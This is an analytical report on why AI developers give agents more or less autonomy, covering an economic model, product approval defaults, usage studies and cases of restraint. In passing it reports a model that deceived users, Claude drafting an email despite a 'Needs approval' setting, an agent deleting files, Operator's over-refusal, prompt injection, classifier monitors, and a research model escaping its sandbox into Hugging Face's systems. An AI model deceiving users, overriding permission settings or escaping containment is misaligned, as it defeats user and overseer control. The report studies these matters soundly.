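A firm chooses too much autonomy only if it bears a smaller share of the harm than it captures of the benefit. The firm in the fourth row bears half the harm and captures half the benefit, so it chooses the social optimum. The firm in the last row captures a smaller share of the benefit than it bears of the harm, so it is too cautious.

Customers keep much of the benefit of any useful product, so *s* is probably well below 1 for agents that developers sell. Whether *λ* is even lower depends on who gets hurt. A customer who expects an agent to damage her own records will pay less for it, so the firm loses revenue. If all the harm fell on customers who foresaw it, the firm would bear the same share of the harm as it received of the benefit, so *λ* would equal *s* and the firm would choose 0.5.

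Harm to people who are not customers does not lower what the firm can charge. Suppose a fraction *e* of the harm falls on such people, such as the owner of a website that an agent breaks into, and they cannot make the firm pay. Then *λ* = *s*(1 − *e*), and the firm chooses 1/(2(1 − *e*)) however much of the benefit it captures. With *e* = 0.375 it chooses 0.8, and with *e* = 0.5 it chooses 1. Harm that customers fail to foresee has the same effect, since they do not subtract it from what they will pay.

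Making the firm pay outsiders in full for harm can push autonomy too low. If the firm captures a fifth of the benefit and half the harm falls on outsiders, *λ* becomes 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.6, and the firm chooses an autonomy level of about 0.17. Too little autonomy also harms people, including the radiologist's patients who wait longer because the software keeps asking questions.

Very large accidents are a separate problem because companies, like the employees Kraakman described, can't pay more than they have. If a firm worth $1 trillion caused $4 trillion of damage, it would pay for at most a quarter of it, however strict the courts were.

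The model also suggests that developers have the strongest incentive to raise autonomy inside their own labs. When OpenAI's agents speed up its own research, the company keeps much more of the benefit than it does from a sale, and no customer can demand controls or a lower price. Yet if those agents introduced a flaw into its next AI model, people everywhere could be hurt.

A firm's managers may give harm more weight than profit alone would justify. Anthropic's legal form requires it to weigh the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of its directors. If the directors took the duty seriously, they would act as if *λ* were higher than its commercial value. The prospectus doesn't clearly show how far they do so. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to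 make real sacrifices for safety, in order to sound like a normal company.

### Commercial reasons for caution

Lawsuits raise the share of harm that a developer bears, and statutes can raise it further. Insurance would normally reduce the developer's loss, but Anthropic warns investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic would then have to pay from its own funds, which gives it a strong reason to prevent accidents that would be expensive but not ruinous.

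Reputation matters more for agents than for chatbots, because users give agents access to their messages, email and bank accounts. At the launch of Dots in September, OpenAI's executives made an effort to reassure users about the model behind it, a day after the company announced it was scrapping a newer model that deceived users. Newton thinks that whichever company best manages the downsides of agents will have a big business.

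A frontier developer also has more to lose than most downstream builders. Friar presents it as a strength that one investment in model research supports ChatGPT, Codex and everything customers build through the API. For the same reason, an accident with one agent could damage sales of all of them, whereas a start-up with a few thousand users and little money risks only itself. This is a good commercial argument for expecting frontier developers to be more careful. It is strongest for accidents that the public can trace to the model, because if the builder's name is on the agent, the builder may take most of the blame.

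Restraint can also reduce a developer's revenue and damage its reputation. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the company has said could jeopardise billions of dollars in revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Anthropic warns in its prospectus of significant reputational harm however the court case ends.

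Business customers have more power over developers than individual users do because each spends so much. About 250 customers each brought Anthropic at least $10 million in the year to September 2026. Many want control over what agents cost. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) reports an AI consultant's claim that a client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. The story is second-hand and the client is unnamed, but others describe the same worry. Altman said in July that every enterprise was now thinking about its spending on AI and the value it got in return. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises companies to avoid long contracts and find out where rising usage charges could hurt them.

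A spending cap limits autonomy in one respect, because it stops an agent that has run too long. But a finance department can cap the bill and still let agents delete files without approval. Customers who fear a damaged database give developers a more direct reason to offer approval steps, as HubSpot does by default with its Breeze agents. Developers can satisfy both kinds of customer by selling controls as options while keeping the most autonomous settings available.

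Scarce computing power has already limited access to at least one agent. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) asked Altman why only Pro subscribers could have Dots at first. He answered that the feature was compute-intensive, and that a limited release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people used it. On 2 December, after what it called efficiency improvements, OpenAI extended Dots at no extra cost to Plus subscribers and, for a trial period ending 13 January, to enterprise teams.

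The shortage limited how many people had a Dot but did not make each Dot ask for approval more often. A shortage could do both if it made computing power expensive enough. Suppose each unit of autonomy in the model also uses computing power worth 20. A firm with *s* = 1 and *λ* = 0.625 then chooses (100 − 20)/(200 × 0.625) = 0.64 instead of 0.8. The best level for society also falls, from 0.5 to 0.4, because the computing power has other uses. When the cost disappears, the firm goes back to 0.8.

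Developers are working hard to eliminate it. Friar reports that one of OpenAI's models helped cut the cost of serving its products by 20%, and that the company plans to start using its own chip by the end of the year. Anthropic's computing contracts run as far as 2045. If that capacity arrives faster than customer demand grows to fill it, the take-or-pay terms will give Anthropic a reason to keep agents running as many hours as it can sell.

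## How developers advertise autonomous agents and set their defaults

Developers advertise agents that need little supervision, but how much an agent does alone depends on its settings. Users who change nothing get the default level of autonomy. Users who change the settings can raise it only as far as the ceiling, the most autonomy the product allows. A company can promise an assistant that handles everything but ship one that asks before spending any money, or advertise careful approval steps but include a setting that turns them all off.

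Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, asked users to approve some actions by default but let them turn approvals off. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, report that during one week of command-line sessions, Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of its tool calls, which are single actions such as editing a file or running a command. Users approved 97.1% of these requests, so they refused about five of every 1,000 tool calls. In 13.4% of sessions, approvals were off from the start because the user had turned on the trust-all-tools setting.

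Those sessions may make up a larger share of Kiro's work than of its sessions, since an agent that never waits can do more. If each did five times as much work as an ordinary session, they would account for about 44% of Kiro's work. A cautious default is weak evidence that people use an agent cautiously when they can choose to give it much more autonomy.

### Operator in 2025

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 as a preview for a limited group of users. The agent used a web browser by reading screenshots and moving a cursor. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document for the launch, describes Operator as helping with groceries, reservations and tickets, "all under the direction and oversight of the user".

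OpenAI ranked tasks and actions by how much harm a mistake could do and how easily the user could undo it. Its Operator agent could shop, since buying the wrong shoes is only a nuisance, but it had to ask before completing a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. OpenAI trained it to refuse banking transactions and share trading. On email sites, where a mistake could expose private information, a "watch mode" paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page.

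OpenAI adopted these rules in response to errors it had measured. It ran the model without safeguards on 100 typical prompts and found 13 mistakes. A user could easily have reversed eight of them, but the other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimates that confirmations removed about 90% of the risk from such mistakes.

Operator asked users for confirmation because OpenAI had trained it to. On a test set of 607 tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases that called for confirmation. At that rate, an agent that sent 50 emails a month would send about four without asking. OpenAI prohibited users from bypassing its protective measures, so it was up to the company whether to relax the confirmation rule.

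The caution made Operator less useful. On a standard test for needless refusals, it avoided them 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, its base model. OpenAI had tuned the first release to refuse too much rather than too little.

### The agents of 2026

OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (April 2026) advertises shared agents to teams. The agents run in the cloud and "keep working even when you're not", and the customer's organisation sets their permissions.

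ChatGPT Work followed on 9 July. MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* describes an agent that carries out multi-step tasks, "using scheduling to work independently". It can act once, on a schedule or when an event occurs, or monitor something for changes. For example, it can update a presentation whenever new feedback arrives by email. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*, OpenAI stresses that users control what the agent can access, how often it reports back and which actions need their approval. With Operator, OpenAI had decided which actions needed the user's approval.

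Meta launched Muse on 8 September for a much wider public. In *Introducing Muse*, Meta promises that once a person shares a goal, the agent helps plan it and then "advances the work on its own". It can fill out forms, negotiate a lower bill or try to sell a car for more. It also makes unrequested suggestions, such as a grocery list based on a recipe video the person saved on Instagram.

Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, checks with the user before sensitive actions like sending an email or making a purchase. A separate agent called Sentinel enforces this by allowing each action Muse proposes, blocking it or referring it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. Users can authorise lower-risk tasks in advance, and can limit a permission to one service, one transaction or a period of time. Muse's autonomy therefore varies a lot between users. One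 person may let it read her email but never send any, while another may authorise a class of errands for a month. Meta's executives told Axios they worry that users will approve requests reflexively.

Three weeks later, OpenAI introduced Dots, calling them "always-on agents built to handle everything" (*Introducing dots*). At the launch, Altman said people could delegate to a Dot as they would to "a high agency engineer or a chief of staff" (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). He also called it "the real deal version of AI we've always imagined" (Fried, 2026, *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*). Only paying users could have one, but Altman told reporters to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday" (*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*).

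The approval rules are narrower than these promises. Ortiz reports that purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature need the user's approval. According to KBY Technologies' *ChatGPT’s Dots Reach Plus and the UK*, OpenAI says that a Dot hands control back to the user for steps such as changing a password or moving money, and that its background research cannot send emails or change anything in the user's apps. Users can add rules, for instance that the Dot may draft emails but must always check before sending them. If users need a rule for that, a Dot presumably sends some emails without checking by default, whereas Operator was supposed to ask every time.

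OpenAI has also changed who gets a Dot by default. At the September launch, enterprise access was in beta and "off by default", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Its *Getting started with your dot* describes a preview for administrators until 18 November, after which Dots become available unless the administrator opts out. On 2 December, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* described them as "enabled by default on ChatGPT Enterprise". Ortiz dates the switch to 13 January, but OpenAI's own pages are better evidence of its settings.

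This default controls who can have an agent, but an employee still has to create her Dot and choose what it may do without asking. In September, an employer had to act before its staff could have Dots. Now staff can create them without the employer doing anything. OpenAI also encouraged use by not counting Dots' work against customers' usage allowances for the first month, and by putting Dots in the bottom tab bar of its new phone layout.

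Anthropic sells unattended work mostly to programmers and to companies that build agents. Besides the scheduled tasks that can repair a checkout page overnight, it offers components for agents that run indefinitely. *Building always-on agents*, its developer guide of 13 November 2026, says such agents "take actions without direct supervision". An always-on agent sleeps most of the time. When an event, such as a message from another program or a timer going off, reaches its inbox, the agent wakes, completes the task, saves a record of what happened and goes back to sleep.

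The guide lists permissions as one of five components that a builder has to put together, along with the inbox, timers, memory and an outbox for results. The builder therefore decides which actions need a person's approval. Anthropic says these agents have become more practical because newer models are better at checking in when they should and cost less, especially on long tasks. On one benchmark of lengthy coding work, Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Claude Opus 5.

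### From acting on request to acting unprompted

| Agent | What can start its work | What waits for a person | Who decides what waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | A request | Purchases, emails, deletions | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT Work | A request, a schedule, an event or a change it is monitoring | Whatever the user chooses | The user |
| Muse | A request, a goal or its own suggestion | Emails, purchases and other sensitive actions | Meta, though the user can authorise lower-risk tasks in advance |
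| Dots | A request, a continuing goal or something the Dot notices | Wallet purchases, password changes, money transfers | OpenAI for these steps, the user for others |
| Claude's scheduled tasks | A set time | Actions that still bring up a prompt in auto mode | Mainly Anthropic, which sets the starting mode |
| Always-on agents on Claude | An event or a timer | Whatever the builder chooses | The builder |

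The biggest change since Operator is that OpenAI now advertises agents that start work without being asked. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (July 2025) described Operator's successor as "proactively choosing from a toolbox of agentic skills". That agent chose how to do a job, but the user still had to request it, for example by asking it to buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast. In December 2026, OpenAI promised that Dots would "find ways to help before you ask".

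OpenAI gives the example of a television that the user bought a few weeks ago. The Dot notices that it is now $300 cheaper, reads the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Operator also sought the user's approval, but the user would have had to spot the lower price and ask for help first.

Approval is a weaker check when the user didn't request the task. A user who asked for running shoes can easily see that hiking boots are wrong. But when a Dot proposes a refund, the user may be hearing about the price for the first time, and she has only the Dot's account of the policy. The agent also chooses what to show her, so her approval can't catch a better offer that it overlooked. The levels of Feng and colleagues describe the user's role in the work, so two agents at L4 can differ in who decided that the work was worth doing.

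Many of the newer agents also use a second AI system to decide which actions to refer to a person. Operator relied on its own model to identify when to ask. Muse has Sentinel, Claude Code's auto mode has a classifier, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a separate check before Dots act. Kiro adopted the same design in November, with an Anthropic model as a reviewer that approves routine actions, blocks those it judges unsafe and refers uncertain cases to the user.

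A separate reviewer can catch an action when a hostile web page has tricked the main agent into not asking for approval. It also makes the default harder to observe, because a developer could retrain the reviewer to let more actions through, and users would see fewer prompts even though their visible settings hadn't changed.

Some limits on agents have hardly changed. Operator refused banking transactions, and Dots still hand money transfers back to the user. Developers have loosened supervision more. Operator stopped when its user left an email page, whereas Muse keeps working after its user closes the app.

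### Control as a selling point

Developers advertise control as well as autonomy, often on the same page. On its launch page for Dots, OpenAI promises in one heading that Dots can work on their own and tells users in another that they are always in control. Both claims can be true if control means setting limits and being able to stop the agent, but a user who wants to decide each step would need a different product.

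Meta emphasizes security when promoting Muse. Each Muse has its own computer in the cloud, the Muse Secure VM, which other people's agents cannot reach. The agent can use a stored password without seeing it, and the user can read a full record of what it has done and plans to do. Meta also plans a version that encrypts everything with a key only the user holds. Most of these features limit what could leak or go wrong, which makes it safer to leave Muse unattended. They are good evidence that Meta wants Muse to be secure, but they don't show much about whether it wants to reduce the agent's autonomy.

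The rule about purchases is better evidence of restraint. Meta stands to lose commission whenever a user rejects a purchase, but it still has Muse ask for approval. Its motive may just as easily be fear of angry customers and refund claims as concern for users, but either way Meta gives Muse less autonomy than it technically could.

OpenAI advertises human control most directly with Presence, a product for companies that want agents to answer customers or handle internal requests. Introducing Presence in July, OpenAI (2026) said that the company using it decides which actions the agent may take, which approvals it needs and when a person steps in. The agent receives only the information and system access its job requires. Staff can test it on simulated conversations before it talks to real people. Codex later proposes improvements based on cases the agent handled badly, and the company's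 staff approve them before they take effect.

The results OpenAI chose to publish for Presence are mostly about handling support without people. Presence answers OpenAI's own English-language support line, where it resolves 75% of incoming issues without human help. In ten days, the improvement process cut the share of calls passed to a person by 15 percentage points. Some of those handovers were probably unnecessary, and callers may be glad to avoid them. But whether a caller can speak to a human depends on the rules set by the company that deploys Presence.

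Controls also help developers sell autonomous agents, because a manager will give an agent more to do if she can restrict its access and shut it off. Approval steps are therefore commercially useful at first. Once customers trust the agent, the developer has less reason to keep these steps, unless accidents or the law provide another reason.

### Promises and performance

Altman's comparison with an engineer or a chief of staff is partly a claim about the quality of the work, since that is why people leave such colleagues alone. Early reviews of Dots by two journalists were favourable. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* reports that Newton's Dot turned down a radio invitation that clashed with his calendar, drafted an email to a lawyer and found the lease and city information he needed for an insurance form. Ortiz, who had long been sceptical of agents, was amazed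 by what her Dot pointed out unprompted. These reviews show that a Dot can be useful, but two are too few to show how often it goes wrong.

OpenAI is more cautious on its safety page than in its launch slogans. According to KBY Technologies, the company says there that a Dot may make mistakes, and that an agent's mistakes can affect more than the chat itself. It also warns of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an email to make the agent act against its user's wishes. As an example of a damaging error by another product, Axios cites Summer Yue, who works at Meta and wrote that an agent called OpenClaw had deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email.

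Approval prompts can stop some errors of this kind, but they do little to prevent poor work. An agent might stop after its first attempt at a report, or overrate its draft, and so not ask for help when it should. A user can approve every email and payment and still receive a report that misses the main point.

A user can check the result of an errand, such as a claim that a television is $300 cheaper, much faster than she can check a piece of research. The promise to "handle everything" covers both, although people have much better reason to leave an agent alone with errands.

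### How much people would still decide

OpenAI calls Dots "an extension of you", Fried reports, which suggests that a Dot makes only the decisions its user would make. Altman compares a Dot to a chief of staff, which suggests the opposite, because chiefs of staff make many decisions that their bosses never see. OpenAI's rules for purchases and money transfers leave some decisions to the user, but an agent that helps "before you ask", as OpenAI promises, has more choice about what to work on.

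Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, told Axios in September that Meta wants to build "personal superintelligence" that helps people accomplish their goals. In this view, people choose the goals and AI does much of the work. Muse's approval steps fit this view, but its unprompted suggestions give it some influence over which goals people pursue.

Anthropic describes always-on agents as "deciding how and when to act". Each run is still a limited task, and the builder has chosen which events can start one. But a builder could remove every approval step and still keep the agent to limited tasks. A user could also still stop the agent, because even an observer at L5 can switch it off.

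Many limited tasks can also add up to a position of power. OpenAI offers Presence for supporting insurance claims. If an agent went from helping with individual claims to deciding most of an insurer's claims, it would affect thousands of people, few of whom had agreed to let it decide. The insurer would still write the policy and could take the job back, but its staff's control over the outcomes would depend on how many cases they reviewed and how often they overruled the agent.

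## Whether developers push autonomy or follow demand

Supply push means that agents become more autonomous because developers offer more autonomy, by releasing new agents, changing defaults or cutting prices. Demand pull means that users want more autonomy and would turn off approvals or switch products to get it, even if developers did nothing. A developer could slow the spread of autonomy just by leaving its defaults alone if supply push is strong, but if demand pull is strong, it would have to refuse its customers autonomy they could get from a rival.

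Users turning off approvals in a product that asks by default is evidence of demand, because they had to change the developer's setting. If autonomy jumps after the default changes, among users who had never touched their settings, that suggests the developer is pushing it. A developer could separate the two better with an experiment that gave half its new users an agent that asks before each action and the other half an agent that doesn't. If 60% of each group worked without approvals three months later, demand would explain the result, but if the shares were 20% in the first group and 90% in the second, the default would explain most of it. The main studies of agent use instead observe people who chose their own products and settings.

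### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

In February 2026 Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which analysed millions of interactions in Claude Code and on the company's API. To protect users' privacy, Claude rather than human readers classified them.

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn, from when it started until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat from mid-January. A programmer who starts 50 turns a day would have a turn this long about once every 20 working days, so the growth affected a small part of most people's use.

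Users also approved fewer actions by hand as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so these users had chosen to give it more autonomy than Anthropic initially did, which is good evidence that user demand contributes to greater autonomy.

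Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic infers that the experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but they may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Many interruptions had little to do with danger. In 17% of those Anthropic sampled, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help.

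In agents that other firms ran through the API, people appeared to be involved in 73% of tool calls, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Claude sometimes mistakenly identified human involvement where there was none, so the true rates of involvement are probably lower.

### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concluded that models could handle more autonomy than they are given in use, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". The length of turns rose smoothly. Anthropic reasoned that it would have jumped with each release if better models were the only cause, so the smooth rise suggests that users were learning to trust models they already had. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4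 to 3.3 per session.

Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns against comparing this directly with its own figures, because METR's figure is the time a person would need, not the time the model runs. The estimate is also for a success rate of only 50%. If an unattended failure is twice as bad for a user as a success is good, leaving the agent alone makes sense only when it succeeds more than two-thirds of the time. Part of the overhang may therefore come from users being reasonably cautious.

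Two other things make the inference less certain. Everyone started with manual approval, so the low rate among new users may partly reflect how long people take to find the setting. Anthropic was also improving Claude Code daily, and many small improvements could produce the same smooth curve as growing trust. The smoothness is therefore better evidence against sudden effects from new models than against developers pushing autonomy in general.

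The user base also doubled between January and mid-February. Suppose experienced users approve everything automatically in 40% of sessions and newcomers do so in 20%. If newcomers' share of sessions rises from zero to half, the average falls from 40% to 30% even though nobody has changed their habits. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, and they may have wanted more autonomy from the beginning.

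Anthropic sells the product it studied, and its advice to policymakers suits its business. It advises against requiring people to approve every action, arguing that such rules would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It would prefer regulators to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. The February study did not compare the harm done under these two approaches, so it supports the advice only indirectly.

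Anthropic published more direct evidence in August, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were asked to approve, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users. The result is still a strong argument against relying on people to approve a long series of commands, but a much weaker one against requiring approval only for a few serious steps, such as payments and deletions.

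### What users did next

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each prompt led to about 10 actions.

People who knew more about the task gave the agent more to do. A typical prompt from an expert led to 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work and other differences, each step up its five-point expertise scale came with about 9% more actions, or roughly 41% more from the lowest level to the highest. This is modest evidence that people delegate more when they can judge the results. The study left out non-interactive use, which is a substantial share of activity and probably the part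 where people make the fewest decisions.

The figures that Anthropic released in August are stronger evidence of user demand. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. Almost half of active terminal users had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. Users evidently wanted much more say in what the agent would do than in each command.

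Anthropic was also pushing autonomy in the announcement that contained these figures. From 14 August, it started new sessions in auto mode on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. It stopped charging those customers for running the classifier, and it asked some people who had chosen a different default whether they wanted to switch. In October it announced the same default for most Claude apps.

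About 38% of users had neither bypassed prompts nor clicked "don't ask again", so the new default removed prompts they had never tried to remove. For people who had been bypassing every prompt, switching to auto mode would add a check on their agents. Anthropic also had a commercial reason for the change. It reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). These customers chose the mode themselves, so some may have been more productive anyway.

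People's choices also depend on what developers offer. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June and found that they tended to offer either frequent prompts or an AI reviewer that users had little control over. A programmer who turns off all prompts may only want fewer interruptions, and might have preferred an agent that asked before deleting files but not before running tests.

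Interviews and a survey of software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also show that demand for autonomy is conditional. How closely practitioners monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how tired or short of time they are. They also care whether they can undo an action and work out afterwards what happened. The share of people who bypass prompts therefore probably overstates how many want an agent to act without limits.

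Michael and Roesner also found a case where the product gave an agent more autonomy than its user had selected. They set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" for creating email drafts, but it created one without asking. Claude's explanation was that it had inferred permission from their request. The only other settings were to always allow the action or to block it, so no setting guaranteed that a user would be asked every time.

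### One product, three groups of users

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and university researchers, compares use of OpenAI's Codex among groups with access to the same technology. Of the people who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the 28 days to 11 June, fewer than 1% of those on individual plans had used Codex, compared with 17.3% of those on business plans and almost all of OpenAI's own workers.

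Johnston and colleagues argue that if only the model's capability mattered, use would be similar wherever the same model was available. They attribute the differences in use to access to files and systems, managers' expectations, workers' skills, and arrangements for checking results. Very few of OpenAI's individual users had taken up Codex, even though people on the free plan had access to it. This is also evidence against the simple theory that developers drive use by making agents available.

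OpenAI gave its staff unlimited use of Codex and encouraged them to use it. In functions such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of the text that workers generated with AI rose from about 20% in early April to 75% within a month, during a company-wide effort to spread Codex that included training sessions. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) describes staff use as an indication of what customers might do once cost, access and training are no longer obstacles. But managers wanted employees to use the company's product, so employees' behaviour may be a poor guide to what customers would choose freely.

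New releases also seem to attract users. TechRadar reports that Codex gained 60% more users in the week after GPT-5.3-Codex was released. OpenAI wants to create demand as well as meet it. Altman then extended free access beyond the launch promotion, and in March Sottiaux, who leads Codex, told Fortune that a version safe for non-technical people could bring coding agents to "billions of users".

These figures mostly count people who use an agent, so they are weak evidence of how often it asks for approval. Running time measures autonomy more closely. The median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours on 11 June, while the top 1% ran several agents at once and averaged about 71 hours a day, more work than anyone could follow in that time. Outside the company, 67.4% of business users never ran two agents at the same time during the week studied. The Next Web points out that every statistic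 in the paper comes from OpenAI, which has a financial incentive to promote Codex.

The evidence that developers are following demand is strongest for programmers, many of whom turned off approvals before Anthropic changed its default. Software is easier to test than most work, so programmers can often check an agent's output without having watched it. There is less evidence that demand came first among other users. A developer that kept cautious defaults would therefore probably slow the spread of autonomy more among office workers and consumers than among programmers.

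### Whether downstream builders are less careful

A developer could promote autonomy and still be more careful than the downstream builders that use its models. If so, people who worry about autonomous agents should welcome frontier developers selling so many of them, and might want those companies to have more control over the agents that others build.

The best support for this view comes from *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which covers 12 chat products, five browser agents and 13 business platforms. The browser agents were among the most autonomous, at L4 or L5, where the user only approves finished choices or watches. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on eight safety topics for each of the 30 agents and found none for 135 of the 240 entries.

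The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* counts 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy. Only four of them, ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, had a system card (a safety document) about the agent itself and not just the underlying model, so the other nine had no published safety evaluation of the agent. Frontier developers made all four. The three products with documented outside testing also came from frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

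Staufer and colleagues rate ChatGPT Agent at L2 to L4 and report that it needs the user's approval for sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout. They rate Perplexity's browser, Comet, which carried on without asking, at L4 to L5. They found no safety evaluation of Comet as an agent, although security researchers had shown that it was vulnerable to prompt injection.

Other evidence makes this contrast less clear. In November 2025, before the index's cutoff date of 31 December, Perplexity added a permission system that required approval before Comet clicked links or filled in forms, according to AlternativeTo's *Perplexity Comet Assistant adds advanced multitasking and user permission controls* (2025). The Hans India's *Perplexity’s Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety* adds that Comet would ask for approval before logins and purchases. The AI Agent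 Index entry for Comet says only that the index's researchers had not come across a case in which Comet asked for approval. They used public information and demonstrations and did not test the agents systematically, so they could easily have missed the change.

ChatGPT's agent mode may also be less strict than the index suggests. By mid-2026, Michael and Roesner found no way to approve or refuse its actions in its remote browser. It opened Gmail without asking permission, although ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode had to ask. Opening an inbox is less serious than spending money, and the agent may still have stopped before a purchase. But it is no longer clear from the comparison that the frontier developer's agent asks more often.

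The gap in safety documents is better established. Frontier developers test their agents and publish the results more than other firms do, but this is not evidence that they give those agents less autonomy. Claude Code was the only agent with public information on all eight safety topics, and a programmer can leave it working overnight. Staufer and colleagues list six business platforms whose agents often run with nobody involved once a company has set them up, and two of the six come from Google and OpenAI.

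Many downstream builders are also more cautious than Comet's reputation suggests. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, reports that in mid-2026 companies used fairly flexible tools such as Claude Code and Codex for internal work, where staff could check the output. They gave agents that dealt with customers narrow tasks and strict guardrails, because a mistake could damage the company's reputation or break industry rules.

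Reid and colleagues expected start-ups to be the first to find uses for highly autonomous agents, since they can take more risks. Yet most of the agent start-ups they knew of supplied tightly scoped agents. This is an informed impression based on conversations with a selection of companies. A narrow agent can be quite autonomous within its task, although Reid and colleagues say that companies deliberately made the customer-facing ones less autonomous. They found that consumers had more freedom, since they can run open-ended agents such as OpenClaw without a risk department's approval.

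The two accounts of downstream builders differ partly because the researchers included different agents. The index required agents to be general-purpose and able to do most of a task with little oversight, and their makers usually had to be large or well known. These criteria exclude most of the narrow agents that Reid and colleagues describe. The index therefore compares frontier developers with some of the boldest downstream builders, and its results should not be applied to the typical start-up.

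Even if frontier developers are more careful than downstream builders, they can cause more harm in total by selling more autonomy. Suppose a developer's agent makes one serious mistake in 10,000 unsupervised actions and a builder's agent makes four. If the developer's agent takes ten times as many unsupervised actions, it makes two and a half times as many mistakes. A developer's care with its own agents also does not by itself limit the agents that others build on its models. Most downstream builders in the index use GPT, Claude or Gemini, so frontier developers earn money from those agents too.

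## When developers have held back, and what they held back

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused training and withheld models, and Anthropic refused a demand from the US government. These decisions are the best evidence that frontier developers want restraint, but most of them had little effect on how much customers' agents do on their own.

A developer can decline to train a stronger model. It can train the model but keep it from the public, or give it only to selected customers. It can release the model but block dangerous uses, such as planning a cyberattack. Or it can limit what agents do on their own, for example by requiring a person to approve every payment.

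A company can do any of these without the others. Anthropic, for example, could stop all training and still remove every approval prompt from Claude Code. Only a limit on unsupervised action restrains autonomy directly. Holding back a model can restrain it indirectly, because people let better agents work alone for longer. But if Anthropic is right about the deployment overhang, that effect is weak, because autonomy can keep growing for some time without a new model.

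| Case in 2026 | What the company held back | How long | Known effect on agents customers already had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, February | Dangerous uses, including fully autonomous weapons | Still in court in October | Federal agencies told to stop using Claude |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Release | About two months, until a similar model went on sale | None |
| Claude Fable 5, June | Dangerous uses | From launch | None |
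| OpenAI, summer | Training, and tool use in its own research | Two weeks for some training, longer for the largest run | None |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | At most 11 days | None |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Release | Cancelled, with a successor out by mid-November | None |
| Anthropic's next model, November | Training | At least six weeks | None |
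| Anthropic's own research, November | Use of each new model to develop the next | 14 days per model | None |

### The training pauses

OpenAI's first pause followed a security failure in July, when one of its research models escaped its restricted environment during an internal test and got into Hugging Face's systems. On 7 August OpenAI also concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the most serious category of cyberattack ability in its safety rules.

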